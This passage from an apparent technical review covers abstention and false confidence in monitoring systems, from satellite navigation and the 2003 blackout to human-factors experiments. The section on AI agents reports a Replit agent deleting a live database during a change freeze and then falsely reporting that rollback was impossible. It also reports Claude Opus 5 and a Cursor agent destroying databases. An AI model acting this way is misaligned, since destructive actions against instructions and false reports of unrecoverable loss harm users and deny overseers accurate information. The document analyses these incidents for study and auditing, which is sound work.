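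Road vehicles are a harder case. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a sideways alert limit of 0.72 metres for a mid-size car on a motorway, with at most one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this would take 300 million failure-free hours by the 3/*n* rule. In cities, signals also bounce off buildings, so several measurements are often wrong at once.

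In *Reliable GNSS Localization Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework*, Gupta and Gao (2021) describe a system that tracks many candidate positions, each of which may fit a different group of satellites. The system declares itself unavailable when the candidates are too spread out or the calculated risk is too high. In simulations, it had fewer false alarms and a lower integrity risk than an earlier method of the same type. They note, however, that such filters are less accurate about very unlikely positions, the ones that matter for integrity.

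*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the aviation method to a car that combines satellite signals with motion sensors. In two road tests, the error never exceeded a valid protection level, though it once reached 96% of one. A bound based only on the estimator's uncertainty estimate left no measurable margin, because that estimate did not account for slowly changing errors in the distances to the satellites. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that successive errors were too closely related for the tests to verify the risk limit.

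In tests with artificial faults, the system withdrew the protection level but kept reporting a position. An AI monitor could likewise keep reporting its best estimate but mark it as no longer guaranteed. Evaluators would have to decide in advance whether to count such an output as an abstention.

These extensions still use equations that relate each measurement to the position. A neural network or language model has no such equations, so an engineer cannot calculate how far one false reading could move its answer. Engineers also know the limited number of ways a satellite clock can fail and have decades of records on how often it does, but nobody can list everything that could make a language model fail, such as an unusual phrase, a misleading log entry or a gap in its training data, or give each cause a probability. A protection level for the model's answers would therefore not have the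 same justification, even if it had held in every test.

Developers can still compare answers, as satellite receivers do. A monitor could diagnose the same incident several times, leaving out a different data source each time, and abstain if the diagnosis changes. This might catch a single faulty sensor or misleading log. It would not catch an error that the model makes every time, just as a receiver cannot detect an error that affects all its satellites equally. For example, the models that blamed the visible symptom in Zhu and Pu's tests would probably have given the same answers with other data removed.

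The same 3/*n* rule applies to tests of AI systems. When asked to eliminate rival causes, Claude Opus 5 gave no unsupported estimates on 72 ambiguous logs. If those logs count as independent trials, its true rate of unsupported estimates on similar logs could still be as high as 4%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 ambiguous logs without an unsupported estimate, and the result would apply only to logs like those in the test.

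Developers can reach lower rates by adding a separate check, as the designers of EGNOS did. EGNOS has two processing chains, one checking the other, and each gets its data from stations built by a different manufacturer. According to Roturier and colleagues, the share of failures that such a check may miss is the permitted risk divided by the probability of a failure. If a learned model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and the permitted risk is 1 in a million, the check may miss 1 dangerous error in 1,000. About 3,000 failure-free trials could support each figure, but every trial of the check would have to involve a dangerous error. The calculation uses the check's miss rate on the errors the model actually makes, and a check that relies on the same sensor as the model may miss far more of these than it missed in the tests.

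## What accidents and deployed systems show

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario, cutting off electricity to an estimated 50 million people. Two computer systems for tracking the state of the grid had already failed that day. One showed its users that it had no valid estimate, while the other gave no indication that it had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs both failures from computer logs, interviews and recorded phone calls.

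The first system belonged to MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in much of the Midwest. Its *state estimator* worked out the voltage at each point and the flow on each line by fitting measurements to a mathematical model of the network. It usually ran every five minutes. Another program used the results to calculate which lines would overload if one more line or power station failed.

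A state estimator can detect some errors in its own model because the flows it calculates disagree with the measured ones. At about 12:15, the disagreement exceeded the acceptable limit because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the automatic runs while he looked for the problem, and he went to lunch without switching them back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted them, but the program could not reach a solution because the model still showed a second line as working, although it had failed at 14:02. At 15:09, an operator mistakenly confirmed that this line was working, which delayed the solution by another 20 minutes. The overload calculation finally ran at 15:41, and normal operation resumed by 16:04, two minutes before the collapse began.

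The second system belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines failed first. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of its control system generally continued to collect valid measurements, so an operator who opened the right screen would have had sufficient data. But the operators relied on alarms to know where to look, and they got no warning that the alarms had stopped.

MISO's state estimator correctly abstained at 12:15 and 14:40, because the measurements and the faulty model together did not support an estimate. FirstEnergy's alarm system produced neither an estimate nor an abstention, and its operators took the silence to mean that nothing had changed. The silence could also have meant that the alarm program had stalled, which called for a different response. The contrast between the two organisations is imperfect, because MISO's estimator also failed silently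 while its automatic runs were off.

| Time | Event | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP, a neighbouring utility, fails and reconnects | AEP, which called FirstEnergy at 14:32 | FirstEnergy's operators, who had no alarm and did not pursue it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server and its backup fail | FirstEnergy's IT staff, through automatic pages | FirstEnergy's operators, because the IT staff did not tell them |
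| 15:05 | The first major line fails for good | Nobody | MISO received the signal, but its software did not link it to the line |
| 15:32 | A second major line fails | A tree-trimming crew that saw it happen | MISO saw an overload and called FirstEnergy at 15:36, unaware of the cause |
| 15:41 | A third major line fails | AEP, which called FirstEnergy at 15:45 | FirstEnergy's operators, until that call |
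| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating | The operator and the IT staff | Apparently the other operators, for a short time |

FirstEnergy's false confidence also led AEP to discount good evidence. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 failure, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat the readings from its own equipment as a "fluke".

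The IT staff had restarted the main server at 15:08 and checked that every program was running, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. The alarm program was running but still frozen. According to the Task Force, by 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

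The operators had about an hour and a half in which to suspect that the lack of alarms meant a fault. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards, criticises them for not doing so. Suppose that alarms on such an afternoon arrive at random, every ten minutes on average, and that the initial chance of a stalled alarm program is 1 in 1,000. If the program were working, half an hour of silence would occur about 5% of the time, and an hour about 0.25% of the time. The chance of a stall would therefore rise to about 29% after an hour of silence and about 89% after 90 minutes. A monitor can make this calculation automatically if it is given the normal message rate.

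NERC's standards now require a separate program that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that this program must keep running when the alarm software stalls, and that operators must be able to see the quality of the analysis they rely on. The restart at 15:08 suggests that the program should check more than whether the alarm software is running. It could send a dummy alarm every few minutes and confirm that the alarm reaches the operators' screens.

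MISO's abstentions did not prevent the blackout. Without an estimate, MISO could not warn FirstEnergy that losing one more line would overload others. An abstention is useful only if someone can get the missing information another way, and here getting it took until 15:41.

### AI agents that misreported a system's state

AI agents now run commands on live systems and report the results, so a wrong report can affect what people do next. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then reported that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed a rollback was impossible because it had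 destroyed every version of the database, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

The agent's report that the data were gone was probably false confidence. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, says a rollback reverses "any database changes". The same passage says that a rollback affects the development environment, and the deleted database was the live one, so the documentation does not prove that a rollback would work. It was still a good reason to try one before reporting that the data were gone. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. Either way, its confidence was unsupported. The classification would change only if a command had returned a misleading result, such as a message that no backups existed.

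The agent may also have been wrong about the database before it deleted anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's later explanation that it ran the command after it "saw the database appeared empty". A query can return nothing because the database is empty, because the query is wrong, or because the agent has connected to a different database. The explanation is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason influenced it. Whether the agent was wrong before the deletion is therefore undetermined.

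A year later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. This time the agent reported the damage correctly. It may never have stated any confidence that the database was a test copy, but destroying it implied some. If destroying a live database does 1,000 times as much harm as stopping to ask, then under Chow's rule the agent should act only if it is more than 99.9% confident that the database is a test copy. It is unknown whether the agent had grounds for that much confidence.

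*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that deleted a company's data in nine seconds. The agent may have misjudged the system's state, or it may have estimated the state correctly and still taken a forbidden action, which would not be an estimation error.

The table applies the classification procedure given earlier to these cases.

| Claim, stated or implied | Classification | Record that would settle it |
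|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent: the data cannot be restored | Probably false confidence | Everything the agent had read about backups, and whether it had tried a rollback |
| Replit's agent: the database is empty | Undetermined | The queries, their raw results and a copy of the database from just before the deletion |
| Claude Opus 5: this is the test environment | Undetermined | The connection settings the agent could see, and how often it had confused the two environments before |
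| Cursor's agent: unknown | Undetermined | The full list of commands, and any output that identified the database |

None of these incidents is classified as an ordinary error. The public accounts leave out the earlier estimates needed to identify one, so this is not evidence that ordinary errors are rare.

### What incident reports leave out

People report incidents mainly when something breaks. If an agent wrongly reports that a backup is missing and nobody needs the backup, the error stays unknown. People also rarely report abstentions, whether correct or unnecessary, even when an unnecessary one wastes an engineer's night. Incident reports therefore make unsupported estimates look like the main problem, whether or not they are more common than unnecessary abstentions.

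Incident reports also don't show how many tasks the agents performed. Suppose one agent causes 10 serious incidents in 10 million tasks and another causes 10 in 10,000. Both could generate the same number of news stories, although the second agent's incident rate is 1,000 times as high. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. The list shows that these failures happen and can reveal how, but not how often. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

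Several reports of one incident may also rest on the same evidence. Most coverage of the Replit case relies on Lemkin's posts and the reply from Replit's chief executive. The AI Incident Database's record reproduces The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which is based on Lemkin's account. Retelling can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a summary partly written by AI, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data.

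The evidence from 2003 is much stronger because the investigators could compare logs and call transcripts from several organisations. But it comes from a single accident, chosen for study because it was so large. Alarm failures that caused no blackout would be just as relevant to how often operators misread an absence of alarms. FirstEnergy's staff told the investigators that the alarm software had failed before.

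### What engineers valued in diagnosis tools

Field studies avoid some of this bias because researchers choose the cases before they know how a tool will perform. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner's *ARGUS* (2026) tested an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The researchers injected ten faults into a test system and showed some of the assistant's reports to six on-call engineers at one company. The assistant named the right cause every time, although two of the diagnoses were only partly correct under stricter marking. All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but distrusted the recommended repairs.

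ARGUS instructs its model to write "Unknown" when it has no evidence for a value. Ordinary code rejects a report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert, such as the logs of a program that keeps crashing. The final report lists how many queries to each data source succeeded, failed or did not run. In the tests, 7 of 82 queries failed, all because ARGUS lacked permission or a password, and every failure appeared in the reports.

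Listing failed queries worked less well for sources that ARGUS could not query at all. In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system could not download a software image. A cloud storage rule had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no connection to the cloud account. It therefore had no failed query to list, and the engineer could not tell from the report that anything was missing. A report that lists failed queries also needs to list relevant sources that the tool cannot reach.

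The confidence label has the same weakness. Senja and colleagues replaced the model's own confidence with a label that code calculates from the share of successful queries and the number of other contributing sources, such as repair guides and past incidents. Both of the partly correct diagnoses would have received "Very High", because every query had succeeded. The three diagnoses with failed queries would have received "High", and all three were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is generally misleading, but it clearly measures how well the search for evidence went rather than whether the diagnosis is right. Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

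Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, studied a tool that investigates failed overnight tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Six practitioners assessed reports on two real failures. They repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts, because it pointed them to relevant logs before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. They found the model's uncalibrated confidence hard to interpret, and worried that a plausible wrong diagnosis would keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. One of them said that if the tool describes something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

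The Westermo reports had a section for missing information, but the practitioners thought it could be hidden at first. They also found mentions of search limits confusing. ARGUS likewise hides its list of failed queries until the reader opens it, so an engineer in a hurry may miss the disclosure in both tools. The practitioners wanted low or medium confidence to appear early, so a short warning at the top might work better, if it appears only when the missing evidence could change the diagnosis.

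Neither study reports how often the tools should have abstained, and each involved six people from one company. The studies are better evidence of what engineers want to see than of how often false confidence occurs.

### Measuring false confidence in operation

To find out how often a monitor is falsely confident, an operator has to check the cases the monitor handled, including the uneventful ones. This starts with a log of the evidence available at the time. The log should contain the raw readings and when each arrived, any queries that failed or returned nothing, the estimate or abstention, the stated confidence, and the versions of the model and its instructions. A summary written by the model cannot replace the original readings. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in network and computer operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) similarly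 treat the record of an agent's tool use as an output that evaluators should score.

A machine's true state often becomes known only later, through a repair, an inspection or a replacement sensor. If a monitor reports a damaged bearing, someone opens the pump, but usually nobody checks a bearing reported as healthy. Auditors therefore have to choose cases at random and inspect some of the machines reported as healthy. They should judge whether the logged data were sufficient before they learn the true state, since a gap in the evidence is easy to overlook once the answer is known.

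The random sample has to include both estimates and abstentions. Suppose a monitor handles 10,000 cases in a month, and auditors check 300 of its estimates and 100 of its abstentions.

| Output | Cases in the month | Cases audited | Audited cases with insufficient data | Implied total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9,000 | 300 | 15 | 450 |
| Abstention | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 600 |

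The monitor abstained on 600 of the roughly 1,050 cases with insufficient data, so its recall is about 57%. It also abstained unnecessarily on about 400 of the 8,950 cases with sufficient data, or 4.5%. Auditing only the abstentions would have given the precision, 60%, but not the recall. With 15 unsupported estimates in a sample of 300, the true total could be anywhere from about 250 to 730, and that uncertainty alone puts the recall between about 45% and 70%.

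The same sample can test the monitor's confidence. Suppose the monitor stated 99% confidence in each of its 9,000 estimates that month, and the auditors find 12 wrong estimates among their 300. The error rate is then about 4%, rather than the 1% implied by the stated confidence. If that confidence were accurate and errors were independent, 12 or more would turn up less than once in 10,000 such audits. User complaints could hide the problem. If users complained about 90 wrong estimates, the complaints would match a 1% error rate, but users would have reported only about a quarter of the errors. The auditors could then compare the 15 unsupported estimates with the other 285 to see whether missing data explain the excess.

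Auditors can check dangerous cases more often than routine ones, as long as they correct for it. If they check 1 in 10 estimates about boilers and 1 in 100 about lighting, each audited boiler case has to count as 10 cases and each lighting case as 100.

When the monitor abstains, it can still record a *hidden estimate*, a best guess that the operators do not see, much like the forced guesses used to test I-CALM. Once the truth is known, evaluators can use these guesses to check whether the threshold is right. At the plant with a 95% threshold, if the hidden estimates were right 98% of the time, that would suggest the monitor is too cautious. If they were right only 60% of the time, the abstentions are justified. In either case, some of the correct guesses will be due to luck.

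### The counterfactual score

A company that buys a monitor may not have access to the estimates the monitor withholds when it abstains. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, propose a way to estimate how good those withheld estimates would have been. Their *counterfactual score* is the average score a system would get if it could not abstain. This score matters if someone may have to use the system's guess anyway, for example when a self-driving car hands back control and the driver does not respond.

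One example has 100 cases, half easy and half hard. Systems A and B both answer all 50 easy cases correctly and abstain on 80% of the hard ones. A would get 80% of the hard cases right and B would get 60%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 60 | 60 |
| Answers that are right | 58 (97%) | 56 (93%) |
| Counterfactual score | 90% | 80% |
| Cases answered correctly, or skipped when the guess would have been wrong | 66% | 72% |

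The last row shows an older measure, which treats abstentions much as outcome labels do. B scores higher on it because B's hidden guesses are worse than A's, so more of B's abstentions prevent errors. For the same reason, A scores higher on the counterfactual score. The older measure suits a plant where an engineer takes over after every abstention. If nobody may be available to take over, the counterfactual score is the suitable one.

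The evaluator can estimate A's score without seeing A's hidden guesses. A answered 10 of the hard cases and got 8 right. If those 10 are typical of the hard cases, A would have got about 40 of the 50 hard cases right, and about 90 of the 100 cases overall.

Real cases do not come sorted into easy and hard, so Choe and colleagues fit two statistical models. One predicts the score, *m*, for a case with given inputs, using the cases that the system answered. The other predicts the chance, *a*, that the system abstains on such a case. An abstained case contributes *m* to the average, and an answered case with actual score *s* contributes

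*m* + (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *a*).

The second term corrects errors in the first model. Suppose that model wrongly predicts 0.9 for A's hard cases. The 10 answered cases average 0.8, which is 0.1 below the prediction, and dividing by 0.2 increases this difference to 0.5. Averaged over all 50 hard cases, the correction lowers the estimate by 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8.

In simulations with 2,000 cases each, the corrected 95% confidence intervals from this method missed the true difference between two systems about 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals that used only the first model missed it 64% to 91% of the time. Both results used flexible statistical models. With simple linear models, the corrected intervals missed the true difference every time.

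The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same inputs, the decision to abstain is unrelated to whether the guess would have been right. Choe and colleagues show that this holds if the test cases are independent of the system's training data. The evaluator must also record the inputs the system used. If the log contains only the type of alert, and the system answers alerts with clean readings but skips those with noisy ones, the answered cases will be easier than the skipped ones and the score will be too high.

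The second assumption is that the system has at least a small chance of answering every kind of case. If A always abstained on hard cases, the evaluator would see only its 50 right answers on easy ones. The guesses it withheld on the hard cases could all be right or all be wrong, so its counterfactual score could be anything from 50% to 100%. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

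Many monitors break this second assumption because they always reject the same kinds of case. Examples are a fixed confidence threshold and a rule that abstains whenever a sensor fails. Choe and colleagues got a correct result in one test with fixed thresholds, but they attribute it to the two systems abstaining on similar images and having similar hidden scores on them.

One proposal is for auditors to require vendors to give every kind of case some minimum probability of being answered. Showing power station operators an estimate that the system would normally withhold could be dangerous, so the vendor could send these answers only to the auditor. A low minimum also makes the audit slow. At 2%, 1,000 cases of a kind that the system normally skips would yield about 20 answers. If 16 were right, the estimated accuracy would be 80%, give or take about 18 percentage points. An operator who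 can get the vendor to record every hidden estimate does not need the statistical method and will learn much more from the same cases.

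## Experiments on people who receive an estimate or an abstention

Scoring rules usually give an abstention a fixed value, such as zero points or the price of a call-out. That value is right only if the person who takes over decides as well as they would have without the AI. Researchers have tested whether people do by showing them an estimate in some cases and withholding it in others.

### Right, wrong and withheld suggestions

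In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket that someone wanted to buy. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated assistant suggested the correct label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous phrases, it gave one group correct suggestions and another group incorrect ones, and it abstained for a third group. Of the 120 people recruited, 108 passed the attention checks.

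| Assistant's output on ambiguous phrases | Ambiguous phrases labelled correctly | Trustworthiness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 76% | 5.78 |
| Abstention | 69% | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.88 |

Correct suggestions raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points compared with abstaining, and wrong ones lowered it by 27. The loss was statistically significant, but the gain was not (p = 0.078). Yet 56% of the people who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

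The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the assistant's performance, competence or trustworthiness. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who fear that an abstaining system will look incompetent. But people gave similarly high ratings to an assistant that was wrong about every ambiguous phrase, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether it deserved trust.

Telling people that an AI model abstained can make their own judgments more accurate than telling them nothing. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI model had been too unsure to classify any of the 80 photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% of the time when they saw "AI model deferred". The researchers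 suspect that the message made people look harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

Adding the model's doubtful prediction to the message brought accuracy back down to about 59%. When people saw only the prediction, a correct one raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, compared with no message. Showing the prediction therefore helps only if it is right more than 63% of the time. The model was right on 58% of the photographs it deferred on, so it was better to withhold the prediction.

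People can also abstain, and an unsupported estimate may discourage them from doing so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them abstain more, but still far less than people without the AI. An operator may therefore stop checking for missing readings they might otherwise have noticed once a monitor supplies an answer.

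### Clinicians and missed treatments

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 259 clinicians on written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians had to decide which of these conditions each patient had and choose treatments.

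Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the AI withheld the predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI withheld its prediction or would have done so.

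| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely. False diagnoses fell, but missed diagnoses still rose from 39% to 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clinicians seem to have become less willing to diagnose a condition when the AI gave no prediction about it.

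Some clinicians may have read the abstention as a hint that the condition was absent. All had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so one instruction may not be enough to prevent this misreading. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen brought the other conditions to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 among those who had. The experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

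Everyone did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change from that baseline, but cannot explain the difference between the two AI groups, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

Developers often evaluate abstention by simulation, assuming that clinicians will do as well after an abstention as they do alone. Suppose a missed treatment does three times as much harm as an unneeded one, and that 100 conditions need treatment and 100 don't. When clinicians see the wrong predictions, they miss 41 needed treatments and give 55 unneeded ones, which causes 3 × 41 + 55 = 178 units of harm. The simulation would predict 133 units after abstention, or 45 fewer. The clinicians' actual decisions after abstention cause 167 units, or 11 fewer.

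### False alarms and trust in silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, assuming all is well when the alarm is silent. An operator with perfect judgement would comply less with an alarm that is often false and rely less on one that often misses faults.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while also pressing a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. This fault occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

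| Alarm | Average time to respond to a fault when the alarm sounded |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Misses faults | 0.37 seconds |
| Sounds falsely | 1.69 seconds |
| None (time to notice the fault unaided) | 0.91 seconds |

Students with frequent false alarms responded more slowly than students with no alarm, probably because they checked the gauge again before pressing the key. Missed faults did not slow students' responses to alarms, but they made students watch the gauge when the alarm was silent. As a result, students caught about 95% of the faults that the alarm missed but tracked the target less well.

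False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. Students in that group had an alarm that never missed a fault, but they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm even while their own was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. Each group had about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

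Evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the warnings were less affected when the system missed a hazard.

An abstention that sends an engineer to look at a pump works much like an alarm. If unnecessary abstentions make the engineer slower to respond next time, each one costs more than the visit alone. If the delays cost as much as the visit, the 95% threshold at the plant described earlier falls to 90%.

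Even correct abstentions may seem like false alarms. Suppose a monitor abstains only when a sensor has failed, and engineers who follow up on these abstentions find 90% of the pumps healthy. Every abstention was correct, but engineers who judge abstentions by the pump's condition may start ignoring them.

*Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a study of 226 people and concludes that people's accuracy can change when an AI passes them mostly one type of case. It therefore advises developers not to assume that people perform equally well whatever the AI passes to them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a person who first improves with practice and then tires. In that model, the appropriate penalty for an abstention depends on how many came before it, so a single fixed penalty is inadequate.

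### How abstentions affect later advice

When an AI abstains on one case, it can change how people treat its next estimate. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. Both groups received good advice on the last two decisions.

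Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted the final advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The two differences roughly cancel when averaged over all participants.

The abstentions seem to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who sometimes got abstentions accepted advice 61% of the time early on and 67% later. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing so much advice, but they estimate that reduced effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. All the advice was good, so the experiment does not show whether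 abstentions help people reject bad estimates.

### Bare messages and messages with a reason

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with and without a reason. They showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers, some right and some wrong. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer none, two or four. Some groups saw only that the AI was unable to answer, while others also read that it had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

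| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction with a bare refusal (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. It made no difference whether the reason given was that information was missing or that it conflicted. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Training a model on these satisfaction ratings would therefore reward guessing, as accuracy scores do.

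Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than decisions, and the reasons given for abstaining in their study did not name the missing item. A monitor could instead report "valve position unknown: position sensor silent since 14:05". An engineer who reads this knows what to check and is less likely to mistake the abstention for a report that the valve is closed. None of the experiments described here tested whether such a message leads to better decisions than a bare "insufficient data". A direct test would give operators the same cases with one message or the other, and record how often they obtain the missing reading and how often they act correctly.

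### Adjusting the error penalty for human response

The laptop and jacket results show how people's responses can change the threshold for giving an estimate. Suppose a suggestion on an ambiguous phrase has a 75% chance of being right. If people copied every suggestion, they would be right 75% of the time, compared with 69% after an abstention, so the system should give the suggestion.

In the experiment, people sometimes rejected right suggestions and sometimes accepted wrong ones. Their expected accuracy with this suggestion is therefore

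0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 42% = 67.5%,

so abstaining is slightly better. A right suggestion gains 7 points and a wrong one loses 27, which makes the error penalty 27/7, or about 3.9. The threshold is 27/34, or about 79%, instead of the 69% that would apply if people copied everything.

These numbers are rough because each group had only about 36 people. The true gain from a right suggestion could plausibly be anything from zero to 14 points. If the loss from a wrong one stays at 27 points, the threshold could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. An operator would need to measure how their own staff respond, and measure again as the staff get used to the system.

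### Trained operators under time pressure

In most of these experiments, people had to decide using only the information they were given. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could not order another scan, and participants in the Serengeti study could not move the camera. In a plant, an abstention is useful mainly because it prompts someone to get the missing reading. The experiments leave out this benefit, so they may underestimate the value of abstaining.

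These experiments also make problems far more common than in normal operation. Dixon and colleagues had the gauge fail in half the trials and told the students beforehand what kind of error to expect from the alarm. A control-room operator may go months without a serious fault and has to work out from experience how reliable the monitor is.

The students worked under time pressure but risked only a small bonus. The clinicians had relevant training but completed an online survey, typically in about 20 minutes, with no patient waiting. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure of a real ward might change how much clinicians rely on the AI. Like the other participants, two conservation experts who took the Serengeti test did better when they saw that the model had deferred, but two people are too few to show how experts in general respond.

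Trained operators are also hard to recruit for long experiments. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested military operators who look for undersea threats. They used a system that marks possible targets. Because the operators were available only during a short training period, they worked with and without the system while alert, but only with it while tired. The researchers had to compare the tired operators with people from an earlier study, which makes it harder to separate the system's effect from other differences between the two groups.
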